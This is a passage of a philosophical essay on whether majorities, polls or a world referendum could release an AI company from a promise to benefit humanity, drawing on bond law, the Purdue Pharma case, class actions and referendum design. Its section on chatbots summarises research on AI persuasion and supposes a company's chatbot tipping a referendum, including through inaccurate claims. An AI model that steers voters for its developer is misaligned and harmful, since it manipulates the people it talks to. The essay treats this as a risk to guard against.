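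Brian Barry's best-known example, in *Is Democracy Special?* (1979), is about five people in a railway compartment with no sign showing whether they may smoke. A vote seems the natural way to decide. Requiring unanimity wouldn't be neutral, because they would first need a default for when they disagree, and the rule would favour whoever likes that default. If smoking needed everyone's consent, one objector could stop it, and if a ban needed everyone's consent, one smoker could prevent it.

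The political scientist Douglas Rae worked out what this means for someone who doesn't yet know which side she will be on. Suppose each passenger is equally likely to favor or oppose smoking, independently of the others.

- If the majority decides, a passenger gets her way when at least two of the other four agree with her. The probability is 11/16, or about 69 per cent.
- If smoking needs everyone's consent, a passenger who opposes it always gets her way, and one who wants it does so only when the other four want it too, with probability 1/16. On average, a passenger gets her way with probability (1 + 1/16)/2 = 17/32, or about 53 per cent.

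Rae gives a good argument for choosing majority rule when nothing is known about the issues in advance and losing is equally bad for both sides. The argument is less convincing if one passenger has asthma. Barry accepted a limit of this kind. He thought a vote looks obviously right in the passengers' case partly because nobody's long-term well-being depends on the result.

The compartment also differs from the dam in that nobody has promised the passengers clean air. Suppose the railway had sold one of them a ticket guaranteeing that nobody would smoke near her. The other four couldn't vote the guarantee away, even though it would stop them from smoking. This favours the status quo, but a promise is supposed to do that. Barry's and Rae's criticism is a good reason to be careful about promising eight billion people something that affects them all, but it doesn't release a company from a promise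 it has already made to each of them.

The criticism is harder to answer if the villagers hold one claim jointly, because the 99 then have the same claim as Ida and nobody has a guarantee of her own. They could sensibly adopt a voting rule, but would still have to decide which one.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offer a way to choose how many votes a decision should require. They say a person should consider two costs. The first is what she can expect to lose when others outvote her, which falls as more votes are required. The second is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises as more votes are required, steeply so near unanimity because each remaining person can hold out for a better deal. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. Here are some invented figures for each person in the village, in pounds.

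| Share of votes required | Cost of reaching agreement | Minor issue: loss from being outvoted, and total | Serious issue: loss from being outvoted, and total | Catastrophic issue: loss from being outvoted, and total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 | 10, total 12 | 400, total 402 | 10,000, total 10,002 |
| 75% | 10 | 4, total 14 | 160, total 170 | 4,000, total 4,010 |
| 90% | 30 | 1, total 31 | 40, total 70 | 1,000, total 1,030 |
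| 100% | 90 | 0, total 90 | 0, total 90 | 0, total 90 |

With these figures, the villagers should decide minor issues by simple majority, serious ones by 90 per cent, and catastrophic ones unanimously. A threshold of 51 per cent has no special status. Rousseau similarly says in *Voting* that graver questions need a vote nearer to unanimity, but he adds that urgent questions need a smaller majority. These two rules conflict when a question about AI is both grave and urgent.

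Getting eight billion people to agree unanimously would take enormous time and effort, so by Buchanan and Tullock's method, a large-majority rule may be better even when a lot is at stake. But this would show only that people would be wise to adopt such a rule, not that they have adopted it. Much like Rousseau, the two economists want unanimous agreement on the rule itself.

### Bondholders who outvote each other

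The law allows some majorities to give up what others are owed. A company that sells bonds, for example, may owe money to thousands of strangers. If the company gets into financial trouble, most bondholders may prefer to accept less rather than ruin it, while a few hold out for full payment.

Under the Trust Indenture Act, an American law from 1939, holders of a majority of the debt can waive a past default on every bondholder's behalf. If the bond's terms allow it, holders of 75 per cent can postpone interest for up to three years. But under section 316(b), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Directions and waivers by bondholders*, nobody can take away a holder's right to receive principal and interest when they are due unless she consents, apart from that postponement and a few narrow exceptions. Bonds owned by the debtor or its affiliates don't count towards either majority.

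In 2017 a federal appeals court held, by two votes to one, that section 316(b) protects the legal right to payment and not the practical chance of getting it. The case concerned Education Management, a company that ran colleges. Most of its creditors supported a plan to move its assets to a new subsidiary, which would leave the hold-outs with claims against a company that had almost nothing left. An AI company could do something similar by moving its work to an affiliate that had never promised anybody anything. It would not need a release, because everyone's claim would still exist on paper.

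The Act doesn't cover bonds sold by foreign governments, but those sold under New York law traditionally also required each holder's consent to any change in payment. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, creditors with about 93 per cent of the debt eventually accepted new bonds worth much less. The rest weren't bound by that decision and sued, and in 2016 Argentina agreed to pay the leading hold-outs about $4.65 billion.

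Most such bonds now contain collective action clauses, which let a majority change the payment terms for everyone. Mexico made them common in New York in 2003 by selling bonds that holders of 75 per cent of an issue could amend. Since 2014, a standard version has allowed 75 per cent across several issues to bind all the holders, provided that everyone gets the same offer. Bonds that the government controls don't count in the vote. Unlike the rule for American companies, these clauses let the majority reduce the principal itself. One reason for allowing this is that a country has no bankruptcy court to go to. Another is that investors can read the clause before they buy, and pay less for the bond if they dislike it.

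In 2012 the Greek parliament added a voting procedure to bonds Greece had already sold under its own law, so that holders of two-thirds of the debt voted could bind the rest. Some small investors complained to the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 2016. The court accepted that Greece had interfered with their property, but found this proportionate in a severe crisis. Its reasoning again justifies overriding a claim. The change also depended on parliament's authority over Greek law, and many holders of Greece's foreign-law bonds rejected the offer and received full payment.

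### Bankruptcy and the Sackler family

When an American company goes bankrupt, its creditors vote in classes on a plan to reorganise it. According to the U.S. Code (2010), a class accepts the plan if the creditors who vote for it hold more than half of the claims voted and at least two-thirds of their total amount. Creditors who don't vote aren't counted. In DailyDAC's example, only ten creditors in a class of 200 vote, so six can approve the plan for the class if they hold at least two-thirds of the amount voted.

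Other rules protect creditors who lose the vote. As Bradley (2019) explains, the claims in a class must be substantially similar, and the plan must treat them all alike unless a creditor agrees to less. Under the U.S. Code's *Confirmation of plan*, a court must approve the plan. If the plan reduces what any class receives, at least one of those classes must accept it, not counting insiders' votes. Each creditor who objects must also get at least as much as she would if the company were closed and its assets sold.

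*The Plan*, a chapter on bankruptcy law, illustrates this last rule with 100 creditors who are owed $100,000 in total and would receive 10 per cent of it under a rescue plan. Ninety-nine accept. The last creditor, who is owed $1,000, would get $100. If she can show that she would get $150 from a sale, the plan fails despite the vote. The majority can decide how to rescue the company, but it can't make her worse off than she would be without a rescue.

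Bankruptcy law binds the minority of creditors because the debtor can't pay everyone, and without a common plan the first to sue might take everything. These reasons don't apply to a company that could keep its promise but would rather not.

The Supreme Court considered a case close to that line in 2024. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, had filed for bankruptcy, but the Sackler family, which owned it, had not. Howe reports in *Supreme Court blocks OxyContin bankruptcy plan* that family members had taken $11 billion out of the company and would contribute up to $6 billion. In return, the plan would end everyone's opioid claims against them, including those of people who objected.

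More than 95 per cent of the creditors who voted approved Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy plan, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Non-Consensual Third-Party Releases in Chapter 11 Plans*. But Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P* (2024) notes that fewer than 20 per cent of creditors voted, so most had not approved the plan. Thousands of victims objected to it.

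The court rejected the plan five to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) describes the "simple bargain" that the majority found in bankruptcy law, in which a debtor escapes its debts by giving up virtually everything it has. The Sacklers wanted the same relief without giving up everything, and the statute didn't let a court release them without the claimants' consent. The decision was about what that statute means. Congress already allows such releases in asbestos cases, and the court said Congress could allow them for opioids too.

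Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the victims might now recover nothing, because lawsuits against the family could drain the company. This is the strongest argument for binding a minority, since holdouts can use up the money that everyone else is waiting for. In this case, though, a deal was possible without forcing anyone to give up their claims. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new plan under which the family will pay somewhat more and only people who agree will release their claims against it.

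An AI company that asked a majority to release it from its promise while keeping its profits would be more like the Sacklers than like Purdue. It would also have to say what it counted as agreement. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Reverses Purdue* points out that the court didn't decide whether someone who fails to opt out of a release has consented to it.

### Settlements for people who never vote

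American class actions go further, since a few people can settle a lawsuit on behalf of millions without any vote. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the class members' claims must raise common questions, and those who sue must represent the others fairly. If the case is mainly about money, members normally receive notice and stay in the class unless they opt out. A judge then hears objections and may approve a settlement only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

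Opting out works well when the company owes each person money, because Ida can leave and sue for her own £100. It works less well for a dam, because if she opts out of a settlement that cancels it, either the company still has to build the whole dam or her opting out achieves nothing. Rule 23 deals with this by not guaranteeing a right to opt out when the remedy is a single order that covers the whole class, so members depend on their representatives and the judge.

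The Supreme Court explained why this may not be enough in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). Twenty companies had agreed to settle future claims by possibly millions of people exposed to asbestos. Those who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, while those who were healthy needed a fund that would last in case they fell ill decades later. The court held that the same representatives couldn't act for both groups, and doubted that any notice could be adequate for people who didn't know they had been exposed or what might happen to them.

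A promise to humanity would raise the same problem on a much larger scale. People who are ill now may want a company to hurry, while children will live longest with the results. If a company asked one set of representatives to give up the promise on behalf of both groups, *Amchem* would be a good reason to object.

### What these schemes have in common

| | Who decides | Rule fixed beforehand? | Similar claims? | Outside review? | What the minority keeps |
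|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company bonds | A majority, or 75% to postpone interest | Yes | Yes, the same bonds | Courts, if someone sues | The legal right to payment |
| Government bonds with collective action clauses | Often 75% | Yes, except in cases like Greece's | Yes, and everyone gets the same offer | None required | Equal terms |
| Bankruptcy | Two-thirds by amount and over half by number, of those voting | Yes, by law | Yes, within each class | A court must approve | What a sale of the company would have paid |
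| Class settlements | Representatives, without a vote | Yes, by law | Enough for common questions | A court must approve | Usually the right to opt out |

Government bonds fit the pattern less well, since their holders get little protection beyond equal terms. But in nearly every case, people knew or could have known how others might bind them before they acquired their claims. The people who decide have claims much like those of the people they bind, and the three schemes with votes limit or exclude votes by the debtor or its insiders. Where there is no outside review, as with government bonds, the buyers agreed to the clause themselves.

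These schemes are also mostly about money. A bondholder who loses a third of her investment can recover, and a court can sometimes correct a mistake, but neither is possible for people killed by something a company releases. The legal examples therefore give more support to letting a majority waive a promise to share profits than to letting it waive a promise to prevent a catastrophe.

### Could a majority release the company?

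If the company owes its promise to each person separately, a majority can't release the company from it, because each person who votes for release gives up at most her own claim.

The exception is a promise that contained a voting rule from the start. The company could have promised each villager a dam "unless two-thirds of you later vote against it". Ida would then have had only a weaker claim, like the buyer of a bond with a collective action clause, and she would lose nothing she had been promised if the others voted against the dam. OpenAI's Charter contains no such rule. If OpenAI added one now, it would reduce what existing promisees are owed, so it would need their consent.

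If the company owes the promise to everyone jointly, everyone must still agree by default to give it up, just as all the adult beneficiaries of a family trust must agree to end it. But a joint claim is easier to put under a voting rule, because its holders already have to decide together what to do with it. They could adopt a rule unanimously, or each accept it on joining the group. The rule should state how large a majority it requires and exclude the company's own people from voting. Someone independent should check that the question was put to voters honestly and that the majority isn't giving up something only the minority needs.

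Earlier, the company offered the village a better flood wall instead of the dam. If the villagers have agreed to decide such things by vote, 99 of them can accept the wall on Ida's behalf. If they haven't, her refusal still counts, though she may have little to complain about if the wall protects her house as well as the dam would. The company might be justified in building the wall anyway, but it would owe her an explanation and perhaps not much else.

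Even where a majority has the authority to release the company, the rule in bankruptcy suggests a sensible limit: the release shouldn't leave anyone who objected worse off than if the company had kept its promise. A majority could exchange a dividend for something worth at least as much to everybody, but couldn't accept a danger to Ida's life in return for cheaper electricity. The limit is less useful if people will die whichever way the vote goes, for example because going slowly delays a cure. It would then prevent the majority from releasing the company even if there were good reasons to override the promise.

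If the promise is owed to humanity as one body, a majority might be able to release the company, but only if the body's rules gave it that power. The university's council can release the businessman from his promise of a library by seven votes to five because the university's rules let the council decide by majority. A vote by the same twelve people at a dinner party would not release him. Humanity has no such rules. Locke and Rousseau would require everyone to agree to form the body first, while on Waldron's view a fair institution that people had a duty to support might be enough. Until such a body or institution exists, a vote by most of humanity would be strong evidence of what people want, and a government with authority over the company might well act on it, but the vote would not release the company from its promise.

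## What a world referendum could and could not do

Suppose every country holds a vote on the same day on whether to release a named AI company from its promise to benefit all of humanity. Every adult can vote, and there is no fraud. No company could hope for a fairer test, and one that won would be very tempted to treat the result as permission.

### Three in ten

According to UN figures that Liu compiled for 2024, the world has 8.2 billion people, of whom 2.4 billion are under 18, so about 70 per cent are adults. If 60 per cent of the adults voted and 70 per cent of those said yes, the company would win by a landslide with yes votes from 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 29.4 per cent of humanity.

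| | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 2.41 billion | 29.4% |
| Voted no | 1.03 billion | 12.6% |
| Adults who didn't vote | 2.30 billion | 28.0% |
| Children | 2.46 billion | 30.0% |

If the world population is 8.3 billion, the company gets 2.44 billion yes votes and the percentages stay the same. Turnout matters more than the population figure, because if only 60 per cent of adults vote, even a unanimous yes comes from 42 per cent of humanity. Yes voters would make up half of humanity if about 85 per cent of adults voted and 84 per cent of them said yes.

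This vote would have no constitution to give it authority, unlike the many governments that take office with the votes of less than a third of the population. If the company owes its promise to each person separately, the vote can release it from its promise to at most 2.4 billion people, and the other 5.8 billion keep their claims.

It may not produce even that many. Karl might vote to cancel the company's dividend because he thinks the whole village should go without, though he doesn't want to be the only one who isn't paid. He is then offering to give up his claim only if the others give up theirs.

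Voters need a secret ballot so that nobody can punish them for voting no, but secrecy also prevents the company from knowing who released it from its promise. If it owes everyone $100, it can't tell which 2.4 billion people it no longer has to pay. It could ask the yes voters to sign a form afterwards, but a bullying employer or government could then demand to see the form.

### Counting by country

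People in small countries may not want voters in India and China to decide for them. The ten most populous countries have about 57 per cent of the world's people. The 97 least populous members of the UN, a majority of its 193, have less than 4 per cent.

The organisers could instead give each country one vote, which goes to whichever side wins there. Or they could require a double majority like the Council of the European Union's, where many decisions need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, which must together have 65 per cent of the EU's population. Worldwide, that would mean 107 countries that together have about 5.3 billion people. The table's figures are based on the same turnout and the same share of adults in every country.

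| How people vote | Yes votes worldwide | Countries in favour | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% yes in every country | 70% | 193 | Passes |
| 90% yes in the ten largest countries, 43.5% elsewhere | 70% | 10 | Fails, with 5% of countries and 57% of people |
| 30% yes in the ten largest countries, 60% elsewhere | 43% | 183 | Fails, with 95% of countries but 43% of people |

So the same 70 per cent can be a clean sweep or a crushing defeat, depending on where the yes voters live.

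Opinions about AI vary by country. GZERO Media (2026) describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, while Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. If India voted yes and every EU country voted no, the yes side would win a count of people, because India has more than three times the EU's population, but would lose a count of countries 27 to 1.

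A double majority is probably the best of these rules for reaching a decision that most nations will accept, but no counting rule changes how many people voted yes.

### Who gets a ballot

By Liu's figures for 2025, lowering the voting age to 15 would add about 400 million people and still leave out 2 billion children. Parents could vote for their children, but a guardian may give up a child's claim only if the child benefits, and nobody can check that in a polling booth. Refugees, prisoners and people without identity papers often can't vote in national elections, so the organisers would have to make a special effort to include them. People not yet born can't vote, though a promise with no end date may be owed to them too.

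Some countries, including China with its 1.4 billion people, do not hold free elections. Suppose a quarter of the world's votes come from countries whose governments fix the result at 95 per cent in favour. The company then needs only a little over 35 per cent of the votes elsewhere to win a majority. The organisers could leave those countries out, but the result could then hardly take anything away from the people who live there, because they had no part in the vote.

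### The question, and who asks it

Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the government proposed a yes-or-no question on whether the country should remain a member. The Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, found that some people thought this wording favoured remaining, so the ballot offered "remain" and "leave" instead. A vote on an AI company would need at least as much care with wording, because the same release could be described by the question "Should the company be free to find cures faster?" or "Should the company be free to break its promise to you?"

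American polls show how much the result depends on the options offered. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a poll described in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, including a ban. These answers are compatible, but campaigners could use them to support different policies. The AI Policy Institute also tried several wordings for some questions and found that support for oversight persisted. Referendum organisers could test their questions in the same way.

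The ballot should also specify which part of the promise would end, for how long, and what the company could then do. British voters chose to leave the EU without choosing what would replace membership, and Parliament argued about it for more than three years.

Many voters would know little about what they were giving up. In a Public First survey, 44 per cent of Americans hadn't known that leading AI labs were trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports on a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent were neutral about AI's merits or answered "don't know". Ordinary elections work despite a good deal of ignorance, partly because voters can correct a mistake at the next one. A promisee who gives up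 a claim may never get it back, so she needs to understand the question better than someone choosing a mayor.

If the company can call the vote, it will pick a time that favours it, perhaps the week after its model finds a cure. It can also keep calling votes until it wins. If it has an independent 20 per cent chance of winning each vote, it has a 67 per cent chance of winning at least one of five. But a second vote isn't always a trick. Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after other governments had given Ireland assurances on points that worried people. A body independent of the company should set the date and decide whether enough has changed to vote again.

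### When the company can talk to the voters

Organisers could bar the company's employees from voting, just as the rules for bondholder votes exclude bonds that the debtor owns. That would remove a few thousand votes out of 3.4 billion. The company's chatbot could influence far more votes, since hundreds of millions of people talk to such systems every week.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. For comparison, other participants had a neutral chat with an AI. The human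 persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to do research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement, compared with a neutral chat | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
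| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The experimenters then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, which disappeared only when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it made, because it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

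In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. But a company that wants to win a referendum only needs people to agree with it on polling day. Suppose its chatbot talks to a fifth of all voters in the last week and moves one in ten of them from no to yes. That is 2 per cent of voters, or about 69 million people, which is enough to raise the yes vote from 49 to 51 per cent.

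A real campaign might achieve much less, because the participants had signed up for paid surveys and most people won't spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about a referendum. The company's opponents could use AI too, but they might depend on the company's own product, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds a system can decide which positions it will argue for.

Companies also campaign in more familiar ways. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, reports that OpenAI urged candidates from both parties to adopt its proposals. OpenAI should be free to speak during a referendum because it knows more than anyone about its own technology, but independent testers should check what its models tell people about the vote and publish the results. In its policy agenda, OpenAI supports a ban on intentionally using AI-generated content to mislead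 voters. This ban would be worth having, but it wouldn't cover a chatbot that gave people true arguments for only one side.

### What people have said so far

Nobody has held a vote like this, but pollsters have asked many people about AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. It sorts people into eleven groups by their other values, and the share with a favourable view ranges from 49 to 62 per cent across the groups. The best predictor overall was optimism about science and technology, so the answers may be weak evidence of what people think of any particular company.

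In September 2026 Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries to choose between pausing the development of more powerful AI and continuing for the sake of its benefits. According to the Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 45 to 51 per cent in each country preferred a pause and 31 to 40 per cent preferred to continue. In each country, 55 to 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Someone can consistently think that AI is good for humanity and that its developers should pause, and we can't infer from either opinion whether she would release a company from its promise.

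Some campaigners want the development of superintelligence to depend on public support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify which public, or how strong its support must be. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, who complained that AI developers had not asked humanity "if this is OK" and added, "We did." The accompanying survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), polled 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. Of those polled, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop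 superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives more detail on Altman's pledge that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI. It proposes that representative government, rather than any one lab, should decide how fast AI develops. The plan is mostly a proposal for a US federal law. A government centre would test the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release them. This might be a sensible way to regulate American companies, but people in other countries, such as Peru, would have no vote.

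Even a perfect poll would not release a company from its promise. If Tom tells a pollster that he wouldn't mind taking the bus on Friday, Ruth still has to drive him as she promised, because he was describing his preferences, not giving up his claim. She would still have to drive him if she were 95 per cent sure that he would let her off, since she could ask him. A company that could predict exactly how 8.2 billion people would vote would know what they wanted, but none of them would have released it.

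### Uses for a vote short of release

In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada held that a clear vote for secession in Quebec, on a clear question, would not by itself end the union but would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. A world vote about an AI company could similarly create a duty to negotiate without deciding the outcome.

A world referendum could authorise a representative to hold the company to its promise by demanding documents, hearing complaints and going to court. This should need much less support than releasing the company from the promise, because people who voted no or stayed at home would keep their claims even if the representative did badly. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults about whom they would trust to oversee powerful AI, which found very strong support for having oversight. A referendum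 could put the same question to everyone. But giving the representative power to end the promise would depend on whether there could be a global demos.

A vote could also provide evidence that an override is justified. Suppose a company has promised to go slowly, and now has good reason to think that going faster would cure a disease. If most patients and most healthy people vote to go faster, that is good evidence that people think the cure is worth the risk. The organisers should publish separate results for the two groups, because a combined total could hide a no vote by the group that would bear most of the risk.

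Voters are better judges of what they value than of whether a technology is safe. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter has an independent 51 per cent chance of being right, a majority of billions is almost certain to be right, but at 49 per cent it is almost certain to be wrong. Most people can't tell whether a model is safe just by thinking hard about it, and their judgments aren't independent because they often rely on the same few sources.

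Voters could also help clarify vague wording. If a company should keep its promise in the sense its audience understood, a vote on whether "benefits all of humanity" means benefiting each person or increasing the total benefit would be useful evidence of that sense. The organisers would need to ask before anyone knows who will lose. If the other villagers decide that "all" means "most" only after Ida's field is under water, they are taking away her claim rather than interpreting the promise.

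Finally, voters could help set compensation. Suppose a company has to break its promise and sets aside $80 billion. Equal payments would give everyone in the world just under $10, while a fund for the 80 million people who lost their livelihoods could pay them $1,000 each. Almost everyone would gain more from equal payments, so we shouldn't expect a majority to protect the people who lost most. An independent tribunal could set a minimum for them before the public votes on how to spend the rest.

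### Taking it back

Once Tom has released Ruth from her promise, he can't restore her duty an hour later. She may have made other plans, and she would have to promise again. Similarly, if a world vote somehow released a company from its promise, a second vote could not revive the promise without the company's agreement, though governments could still regulate the company. If the company won the release by deception, the release was never valid, so nobody needs a second vote to withdraw it.

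The organisers could avoid some of this trouble by having the release end after five years unless voters renew it. By Liu's figures, more than 130 million people turn 18 each year, so over 650 million new adults could then vote on a decision that others had made without them. Alternatively, the release could take effect only after a second vote confirmed it ten months later. Most of the effect of any chatbot campaign should have worn off by then, although the company could run another.

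Neither arrangement helps if the company uses its freedom to do something permanent, such as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download. Voters could refuse to renew the release after five years, but they couldn't delete the copies.
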